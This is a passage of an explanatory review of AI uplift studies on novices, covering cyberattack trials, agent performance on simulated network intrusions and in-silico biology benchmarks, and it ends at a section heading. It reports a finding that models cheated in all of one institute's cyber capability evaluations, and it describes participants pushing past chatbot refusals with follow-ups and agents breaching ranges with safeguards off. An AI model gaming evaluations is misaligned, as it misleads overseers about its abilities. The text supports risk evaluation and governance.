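# Do AI uplift studies of non-experts generalize from cyber to biology and other hazardous domains?

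## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study tests how much better people do at a task when they have AI. Researchers give some participants AI models and the others the ordinary tools for the job, usually a web browser, then compare the results. The method comes from medicine and economics, and many of its uses are harmless, such as trials with programmers, customer-service staff and law students. Others concern dangerous or dual-use work (work with both legitimate and harmful applications), such as breaking into computer systems or handling biological materials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers experienced in running these trials, and seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt with misuse by an attacker.

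Uplift is how much better a person performs with AI than with the comparison tools. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), an early official description of the method from the UK body since renamed the AI Security Institute, named internet search as the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts only what a user gains beyond what conventional tools allow, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook the user could have found provides no uplift.

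The word "uplift" implies that AI helps, but it may not. The UK AI Safety Institute warned that models are often wrong and can leave a novice worse off. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". "Uplift" is still the common term, so readers can expect to see studies report zero or negative uplift.

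### Uplift, test scores and agents

A benchmark measures how well a model completes a fixed set of questions or tasks on its own, with no human participants. The score shows what the model can do when given a well-posed question, though people often cite it as if it were uplift. It doesn't show whether a beginner would think to ask that question, spot a wrong answer or manage to act on a right one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices AI models to use on computer-based biology problems and found that the models working alone often outscored the novices using them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly concludes from a laboratory trial it helped to run that a trial measures a combination of the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it.

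Work that an agent does alone is not uplift either. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps itself, running commands and reacting to the results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that agents with very little guidance solved practice attacks that people with AI chatbots had almost never completed. This is an important result about agents, but no person's performance improved in the experiment, because the person did almost nothing.

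To distinguish these quantities, Vaccaro and colleagues call for three conditions in every study: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Suppose 10% of novices finish a task with ordinary tools, 20% finish it with AI, and the AI alone finishes it 90% of the time. The uplift is 10 percentage points. The AI's much higher success rate alone suggests that the participants' involvement hurt performance, and that novices willing to hand over the whole task might do far better with the same model.

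### The parts of a study

Uplift studies define "novice" differently. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which METR helped to run, admitted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, though half of those recruited came from biological fields. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In every domain except the nuclear one, participants needed at least one relevant college course, and nobody with a completed major or minor in the subject could take part. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of their backgrounds. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends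 that evaluators state how they defined "novice".

A novice in biology may be experienced with AI, or the reverse. One researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used these tools will probably gain little from them, but might succeed after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of AI training before the trial. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had already worked on testing language models. No study recruits real attackers; the participants are students, professionals and paid volunteers, who have different motives and much less at stake.

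Researchers then randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated and technically skilled might choose AI more often, and researchers would mistake the effect of those traits for an effect of AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to AI, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to that access after accounting for chance. This design is called a randomized controlled trial. In a variant, each person does some tasks with AI and others without it, and researchers compare that person's results across the two conditions. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten participants, alternating the conditions on a fixed schedule, and randomly assigned 47 others, all with programming experience, to one condition each.

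The control group can usually use the open internet but not AI, which has become hard to arrange now that search engines show AI summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Zhang and colleagues had control participants switch to a search view without summaries, but acknowledge that they could not rule out secret use of AI elsewhere. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects more cheating in these trials than in drug trials, because patients in a control group can rarely get hold of the drug. If AI does help, each control participant who secretly uses it reduces the measured gain.

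The AI group normally has the internet too, plus one or more models. Developers add guardrails (refusals and filters) to stop models from helping with harmful tasks. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters off, but in the trial reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), half of the AI group ran into refusals. Two trials that both report "AI access" can therefore have tested rather different things. Developers also update models without notice, so the model may change during a study.

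The endpoint is the outcome that a study counts, such as completing an intermediate step or finishing a whole chain of tasks, which is closest to the feared harm. Careful researchers choose the main endpoint and register it publicly before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick whichever outcome looked most striking. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, makes a good case for measuring success at many points along a procedure instead of giving a single yes-or-no verdict. The choice of endpoint can change a study's result. In both the computer-attack trial and the laboratory trial, AI seemed to help more with early steps than with finishing. An endpoint also covers only the route that the researchers chose to test. As one researcher pointed out to Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route does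 not rule it out on the others.

The final step is scoring. Participants always know whether they have AI, which can change how hard they try, but researchers can hide from scorers which group produced each piece of work. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff received them in mixed batches with the groups concealed. The specialists who graded weapons plans for Gupta and colleagues also did not know who had used AI.

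### Reading the numbers

In a hypothetical trial, 10% of the control group and 20% of the AI group succeed. The percentage-point difference is the AI group's success rate minus the control group's, or 10 points. The risk ratio is the AI group's rate divided by the control group's, or 2. ("Risk" is a term from medicine that here means only the chance of the outcome.) The odds ratio is the AI group's odds divided by the control group's, where odds are the number of successes per failure. The odds are 10/90, or about 0.11, in the control group and 20/80, or 0.25, in the AI group, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

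An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same data. The gap is small when success is rare and large when it is common. Different success rates can also give the same risk ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show how often people succeeded.

| Control group | AI group | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
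| 40% | 80% | 40 | 2 | 6 |

Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio as the main measure because it has no units and can be compared across tasks. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat this as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. In a small trial, however, one lucky success in the AI group would produce the same result, so a reader needs the two success rates as well as the ratio.

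Any of these figures could partly reflect chance. A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval around the hypothetical 10-point difference runs from roughly 0 to 20 points; with 1,000 in each, it runs from about 7 to 13.

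Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If AI raises success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people per group has only about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. About 200 per group would bring the chance to 80%. The computer-attack trial had 157 participants in total and the laboratory trial had 153, so for the same effect their chance is closer to 40%. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't establish that there was no uplift, and Vaccaro and colleagues want any claim of safety to rest on a separate test showing that the effect is too small to matter.

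Differences between groups are even harder to detect when the task is very hard. In the top row of the table, AI doubles the success rate, but with 100 people per group, we would expect only one success without AI and two with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, which hides differences between the groups, this is called a floor effect, and it affected both of those trials.

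Researchers disagree about how much proof to demand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a study should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Either requirement would raise the number of people needed per group in the invented trial above 300.

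### Four ways of scoring success

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a type of security exercise, participants break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. They submit the string, and a program checks it. The check takes a moment, costs almost nothing and settles whether the break-in worked. How closely the practice system resembles a real one is much more debatable, partly because many real systems have somebody defending them.

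An answer key also makes scoring mechanical, once experts have written it. Zhang and colleagues scored most of their biology tasks this way. The weakness is that someone who can answer a question about a task may not be able to do the task. Keys can also leak, and a few participants in that study found some of the questions posted online.

A physical measurement uses an instrument instead of an answer key to score participants' work. In the laboratory trial, participants handed in samples and staff measured the contents, so participants got no credit for describing a procedure well. Measuring results this directly took an eight-week study in a working laboratory, and METR puts the cost at $1.9 million.

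When a task is too dangerous to carry out, studies have to rely on expert opinion. Gupta and colleagues had specialists rate each part of a weapons plan for accuracy and completeness and estimate its chance of success. Such a score is a forecast, since no one will try the plan. Experts disagree with one another, which adds noise and can hide a real difference between groups. They may also give higher scores to well-written plans. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this problem among the threats to a trial, since AI can raise scores through fluency or length without improving the ability that the score should reflect.

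### Checkable for whom?

Success is checkable when a test can confirm it without expert opinion. The test can be an automatic check, an answer key or an instrument, and it can take anywhere from a second to days. This definition leaves open who can see the result, and when.

The person doing the task needs to know whether the last step worked. Novices often cannot tell good AI advice from bad, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason why models that excel on benchmarks may do less for beginners. Quick feedback can make up for this. When a command fails, the novice sees the error, reports it to the model and tries again, without needing to understand why the first suggestion was wrong. A participant answering a biology question gets no such feedback, because only the researcher sees the answer key.

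How easily a result can be checked determines how far researchers can trust the score. A clear test reduces the potential for bias and for disagreement between graders, and it makes large studies affordable. These benefits hold even if the test gives participants no feedback while they work.

Developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks many times and reinforcing whatever led to a good result. A model can train on far more attempts when a program can score each one in seconds than when each takes weeks at a laboratory bench. It may therefore be better prepared for one domain than for another before any novice uses it.

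### Why developers and governments want the answer

The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks, which base safeguards and release decisions on what a model can do. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. Gupta and colleagues compared several frameworks and found that they largely depend on whether a model gives people without expertise a material advantage in producing and using a weapon. OpenAI, as quoted by Vaccaro and colleagues, commits to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. The European Union's AI Act also requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report on their safety testing.

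As long as models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, METR explains, companies could cite the low scores as evidence that the risk was small. Models now beat the experts on most of those tests, and a high score doesn't show what a novice could do with a model's help. Trials with people can address that question, but they are slow enough that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running.

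Nobody can run a new trial for every model in every hazardous domain, so it matters whether findings on novices in computer security, where testing is easiest, also hold for biology and weapons planning. Comparing headline figures will not settle this, and Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from studies as different as written tests and laboratory work. It is more useful to ask what produces the gain. If novices benefit in computer attacks because they see immediately whether each attempt worked, the benefit should fade where feedback is slow or ambiguous. If they benefit mainly because the models are good at the subject, slow feedback may offer much less protection as models improve at biology.

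## Computer attacks: a trial of novices and a retest with AI agents

Uplift should be easier to detect in computer security than in other hazardous domains because success is quick to check. Even so, two studies of people working with chatbots, one in 2024 and one that began in 2025, found no clear gain for novices on complete attacks. Within months of the later study, AI agents had solved all of its challenges with almost no human help.

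### Meta's volunteers in 2024

Meta ran an early experiment of this kind with 62 employee volunteers and Llama 3 405B, then its largest model (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half the volunteers were experts in offensive security, who break into systems professionally to find weaknesses, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice system with only a search engine for help, then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with the model available in a chat window. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

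With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each one. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither change in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase with or without the model. The 22% is relative, so a novice who averaged two phases unaided would complete less than half a phase more with the model.

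Even this small gain is hard to interpret because everyone did the AI hour second, and novices may have improved because of what they learned in the first hour. If half the volunteers had started with the AI hour, practice would have affected both conditions equally. Other problems would have reduced the measured gain. Some sessions overran into people's meetings, and some volunteers sat through long answers instead of interrupting the model because they wanted the observers to have the full text. Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent", which seems fair.

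The model itself was poor at hacking. When the researchers let it run attacks by itself in 85 runs, every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. One of the experts said the AI was "as bad as I am" at these systems. So even a novice who used the model perfectly in 2024 would not have got very far.

### RAND's randomized trial

The UK's AI Security Institute later commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to run a larger and better-designed test of attackers below expert level, about whom researchers knew little. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people eight hours to work on a set of security challenges. Half the participants had AI and half did not. They ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The models included some of the best then available: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus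 4.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People used them as chatbots, so they had to carry out the models' suggestions themselves.

The challenges formed three attack chains that together covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Each chain was a capture-the-flag exercise with a series of questions, so the researchers could count completed chains and also see how far people got.

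The uplift in completed chains was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, regardless of participants' skill. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants.

The 18-point gain is uncertain because it comes from only part of the sample. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and that 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points, which is compatible with no effect and with AI nearly tripling the success rate.

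Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the difference between the 18-point and 5-point uplifts may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern from other studies in which AI helps the least skilled people most. The evidence for this is even weaker, because comparing two uplifts combines the uncertainty in both. If the groups were equal in size, the interval around the 13-point gap would be about 1.4 times as wide as the interval around either uplift. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain, since more of them could presumably finish it without AI.

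The floor effect on the harder chains would hide a small gain from AI, but the results can still rule out a large one. If two of the 78 or so people with AI had finished a chain, the true completion rate for people like them would very probably be below 10%. Chatbots of 2025 had clearly not enabled the average participant to carry out those attacks within a day.

RAND's participants had quick feedback throughout, and most still got stuck. This bears on the idea that such feedback is what lets novices benefit from AI, because it was not enough for novices who were passing messages between a chatbot and a target.

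#### Early steps, speed and refusals

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, instead of making them better at every step. If that is right, chatbots could lead attackers to persist where they would once have given up, and the researchers advise companies to prepare for this.

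But part of the pattern could be arithmetic. If AI raised the chance of passing each question in a chain of five from 50% to 60%, the AI group would be 10 points ahead after the first question. After the fifth, about 8% of the AI group and 3% of the control group would be left, a gap of only 5 points, even though AI helped just as much at every step. The risk ratio would have grown from 1.2 to about 2.5. A percentage-point gain that shrinks along a chain is therefore weak evidence that AI only helps people get started.

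Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures are also subject to selection bias because researchers can only time people who finish, and a larger sample would not fix this. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the finishers. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and 2.2 would understate the benefit to novices who could have finished either way.

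Guardrails also hindered the AI group. Half of the group met refusals, and 40% of those participants, about a fifth of the whole group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what novices could do with the versions of commercial chatbots available to the public, which is sensible if the worry is an amateur with a subscription. It probably understates how much the same models could have helped someone with unrestricted access.

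### The retest with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and a second report four weeks later. In the second report, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. The people overseeing the agent did little more than deal with processes that had hung.

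These included the chains that novices and technical participants had almost never finished in eight hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the month after the trial ended. The finding that chatbots gave novices little help with whole attacks became public more than three months after that release, when the public could already use a model that could carry out whole attacks itself.

A trial that takes nine months from first participant to publication will often have this problem. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracked the length of security tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The institute had estimated in February that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between the trial's first session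 and its publication. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

The retest used newer models and had them act on the target directly instead of advising a person. Sperisen and colleagues didn't run the 2026 models as chatbots or the 2025 models as agents, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

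Evidence from hacking contests suggests that having novices work through a chatbot was a large part of the problem. GPT-5 was one of the models in RAND's trial. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), published while that trial was still running, reports the model's results in elite capture-the-flag competitions. In one of the year's hardest events, GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the field and between two of the top-ranked teams in the world. It solved problems of medium and higher difficulty in 20 to 40 minutes. The comparison is loose because contest problems differ from RAND's chains, but a model at this level very likely had the knowledge to help with most of what RAND's novices were attempting.

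In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers studied 41 contestants who had an AI assistant, then ran four autonomous agents on the same fresh set of challenges. The agents beat most of the human teams and reached second place overall. The researchers' explanation is that human prompting was a bottleneck. An agent decides what to try next and which tool to use without waiting for someone to ask the right question.

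### Could a novice do the same?

The title of RAND's second report puts these attacks "within reach of novices", but researchers ran the agent in the retest and no novices took part. For the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, RAND has results for people alone, people with a 2025 chatbot, and a 2026 agent alone. It has no results for novices with a 2026 agent, the combination the title describes.

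The inference has considerable support. The prompts needed no expertise, so a novice could plausibly have written them. The person also had little to judge, because the agent read the error messages and the hidden string showed whether it had succeeded. Sperisen and colleagues say the remaining barrier is installing and running Claude Code. They admit that some non-technical people would find this daunting, but point out that a chatbot can talk them through it.

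The researchers had some advantages over a beginner. They knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognize when an agent had stalled. A beginner might stop a run too early or interfere with one that was going well. The researchers also saw one model use progress that another had left behind on the same target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a warning about real systems that have been only partly repaired. It also means that at least one run did not start from scratch, which would make the agents look faster and cheaper than they are.

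That episode shows a limit of automatic scoring. The hidden string proves that the agent reached the end, but not that it took the route the test was meant to measure. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Success in this domain is easy to check, but somebody still has to read the logs to see how the agent achieved it.

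The claim about novices is probably right for RAND's own challenges. It would not be hard to test by giving some beginners the agent and others a chatbot, with two hours each. The claim is more doubtful for targets that are bigger or less well specified, because someone may have to decide where to look and when to change course.

#### When people steer the agent

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran the experiment that comes closest to filling the gap. They studied penetration testing, in which people attack an organization's systems with its permission and report the weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience of this work, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network,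 with no list of questions to follow.

All 40 people got into the outer, internet-facing part of the network. Of the 20 with the agent, 13 then compromised something on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. That is a difference of 50 percentage points and a risk ratio of 4.3. Ignoring the pairing, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 24 to 76 points, which excludes zero despite the small groups. RAND's trial had almost four times as many people but detected far less, so a small sample alone cannot explain its weak result. An effect like the one Yu and colleagues found would have shown up in RAND's data, at least on a chain that was neither trivial nor nearly impossible.

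The researchers also ran the same agent without a person. It found 22 weaknesses, compared with an average of 5.6 for people working without AI, but it never got into the internal network. People with the agent averaged 15.3 weaknesses and usually got further into the network. Their most common type of intervention was choosing the next target or method, which accounted for nearly half of the 1,131 interventions. On this task, human direction seems to have added something the agent lacked, which is the reverse of what the contests suggested.

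One autonomous run is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was not the strongest model available. A bigger problem for applying the result here is that the study did not recruit its participants as novices. Someone who has done penetration tests knows which discoveries are worth pursuing, but a beginner who steers the agent may do no better than the agent alone, or may steer it away from the answer. Skill without AI also mattered, since the highest individual score in the study came from someone in the control group.

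Two reports, neither of them a controlled trial, support the view that computer attacks now require less skill. Forescout, a security company, had examined whether someone with limited experience could use a chatbot to find and exploit software flaws. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, Forescout looked at this again with AI agents and concluded that some public models could now find and exploit flaws without elaborate prompting. False positives were still common, and only a few models could handle the harder tasks.

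The other report, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026), describes a real crime in which an inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies. AI agents did most of the work, and the attacker left obvious security holes in the operation. The case proves that such an attack can happen, but it gives no success rate because nobody knows how many other beginners tried the same thing and failed. There is also no way to tell what this person would have managed without AI.

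### NeuroGrid: many teams, weak controls

The largest comparison of people with and without AI in this field comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest held in November 2025 by Hack The Box, which runs online hacking exercises and security training. The contest had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's report for heads of corporate security, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

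Weaker teams had the larger advantage in challenges solved and the smaller one in speed. Across all active teams, the solve rate with AI was 3.2 times the rate without it. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top quarter of teams, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top twentieth. Speed went the other way. AI teams were 1.4 times faster across everyone who solved anything, but 4.1 times faster in the top twentieth. (The trade publication account in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* has AI teams slightly slower on average overall, so the 1.4 may depend on the report's use of median times.)

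The solve-rate pattern appears to support the skill-levelling that RAND's trial weakly suggested. Even with just over a thousand teams, it deserves much less weight than a randomized trial, for several reasons.

The teams chose which side to enter. People who sign up for an AI division are likely to be enthusiasts or professionals, and some of them build hacking agents for a living. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the developers of the winning AI entry, describes a purpose-built system that solved 15 challenges in its first hour and took 64 minutes to reach a score that took a rival more than a day. Comparing such an entry with an ordinary human team measures a specialized product and the people behind it, so it doesn't estimate how the human team would have done with AI access.

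"Weaker" has an odd meaning here too, because Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking in the contest rather than by skill measured beforehand. AI affects the ranking, so a low-ranked AI team and a low-ranked human team may have little in common. If the company applied its cut-off to AI and human teams separately, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams.

The shrinking ratio could also be a ceiling effect. Where human teams already solve 55% of the challenges, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8, even if AI teams solve all of them. The choice of measure also complicates the report's claim that AI helps most at medium difficulty, where the ratio peaks at 3.89. On the very easy challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human teams 19.1%, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On the easy ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, so the ratio was higher but the gap was only about 14 points. A company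 deciding where to use AI and a government worried about the number of successful attackers might reasonably draw different conclusions from these figures.

Hack The Box sells training, and its report recommends that companies buy more of it. The company warns that beginners who solve more challenges with AI are under a "productivity illusion" because they cannot check or direct the agent's work. This may well be true, but the contest can't show it, because it recorded only solved challenges and times, not what anyone learned. Not understanding the agent's work would hardly matter to an attacker, who could still break in.

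In November 2025, before the models in RAND's retest existed, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

### Agents against whole networks

RAND's chains were short compared with a real intrusion, and Claude Code completed all of them, so the test couldn't show how much more it could do. The AI Security Institute has built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a long sequence of different steps. The results measure the performance of agents, not uplift, but they are relevant to novices because they show how much of an attack an operator can leave to the agent.

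The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. One imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which the paper estimated would take an expert 14 hours, though the institute has since raised its estimate to about 20. The other imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. On the company network, with the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22.

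Opus 4.6, one of the two models used in the RAND retest, completed less than a third of the longer attack on average. In early 2026, a novice with Claude Code had an agent that could finish RAND's exercises but not a full simulated intrusion. "Offensive cyber", the term in the title of RAND's report, includes tasks of widely varying difficulty, and the retest sampled the easier ones.

Performance also improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, when the researchers raised the models' computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). This matters for beginners in particular, because paying for a longer run takes no technical skill.

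Models improved abruptly after February. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first complete runs of the 32-step attack in the spring. By December, the institute had a much harder range that two models could beat reliably.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network, 32 steps) | GPT-4o | 1.7 steps on average |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 steps on average |
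| | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | finished 3 of 10 runs |
| | GPT-5.5 | finished 2 of 10 runs, and 3 of 10 in a later report |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | finished 6 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system, 7 steps) | most recent models up to February 2026 | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy (company network with stronger security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | never finished |
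| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | finished every completed run |

The step averages come from runs with the smaller budget of 10 million tokens, so they slightly understate those models' performance compared with the later ones. Mythos Preview improved between its two versions without a new model release. This makes it even harder to keep studies of people current, because a trial can name the model it used and still be out of date by the next update.

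Zero Energy is a harder kind of test. On the earlier ranges, the attacker starts inside a weakly protected network where the designers have planted weaknesses that lead to the goal. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security controls and no deliberate route through. The models found paths that its builders had not planned. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

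This partly answers the doubt that *Beyond Automation* raised. In that study, a modest model needed a person's help to get past the outer part of a network. A year-end frontier model got through a better-protected network with no human help, so on practice networks the strongest agents no longer seem to need whatever experienced testers had been contributing. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

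A novice cannot simply repeat the exercise, because the institute tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. For the public versions, the guardrails that slowed half of RAND's AI group may now be a bigger barrier than lack of skill. But such guardrails protect only models that run on a developer's own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the leading ones matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive in the first half of 2027, after less time than RAND needed to run its trial of novices and publish the results.

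## Biology questions answered at a computer

RAND's novices showed no clear gain on complete attacks, despite quick feedback. In the main study of novices answering biology questions, AI produced a large gain even though participants had no such feedback. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, published the study in February 2026. It covered 57 people and eight benchmarks, and all of the work was in silico, meaning at a computer with no physical materials.

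### Two experiments in one

Ten of the participants had backgrounds outside science and engineering, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology, although one of them was studying computer science. Over two months they answered questions from six benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. World Class Biology tests knowledge that few experts have, LAB-Bench covers research skills such as reading papers and figures, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions. Participants had 90 minutes for most questions and up to six hours for the longest.

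These ten people alternated, doing one task with AI and the next without it, so a clever or diligent person raised the scores in both conditions. Alternation also avoids the practice problem in Meta's hacking experiment, but it can't prevent carry-over. Someone who learned about a method from a model one day could use that knowledge in a control task the next, which would shrink the measured gain.

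The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one of four long coding tasks, either with AI or without it. Three tasks came from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) and took up to five hours. The fourth, Long-Form Virology, was a six-part design problem that took up to 13 hours. Assigning each person to one condition makes sense because people can't attempt a problem fresh after working on it, but differences in ability then add noise. Only about 15 people attempted each task, with seven or eight in each condition.

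The AI group could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The control group had only the internet. Every half hour, people in both groups wrote down their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100.

### Against other novices and against experts

After adjusting for variability, Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Both adjusted percentages look low next to the raw scores. Novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3% and 10.4% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The adjusted figures probably describe a typical person on a typical question, whereas easier questions raise a raw average.

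The control group's scores were close to what guessing would produce. In the three laboratory-methods tests, a participant has to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten and gets no credit for a partly correct selection. With five statements there are 32 combinations, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. Up to 90 minutes of web searching apparently helped the control group little, and one of them wrote that the available sources were too complex to understand. The AI group's advantage doesn't depend on the strict marking. When the researchers counted how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer, the AI group was closer at every half-hour check.

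The AI group scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. Its scores also rose over time on most of them, while the control group's barely changed, so extra time seems to have helped people more when they had a model to question. The largest gap, 77.8% versus 16.7%, was on an ABC-Bench coding task, but it is based on only about 15 people. Both groups scored zero on another ABC-Bench task.

Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. But the two groups worked under different conditions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the laboratory-methods tests. The experts could use the internet but not AI or colleagues. The result shows that a novice with AI can reach answers that used to take years of training, but it doesn't show whether novices would keep up with experts who also had AI.

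### The long task where AI made no difference

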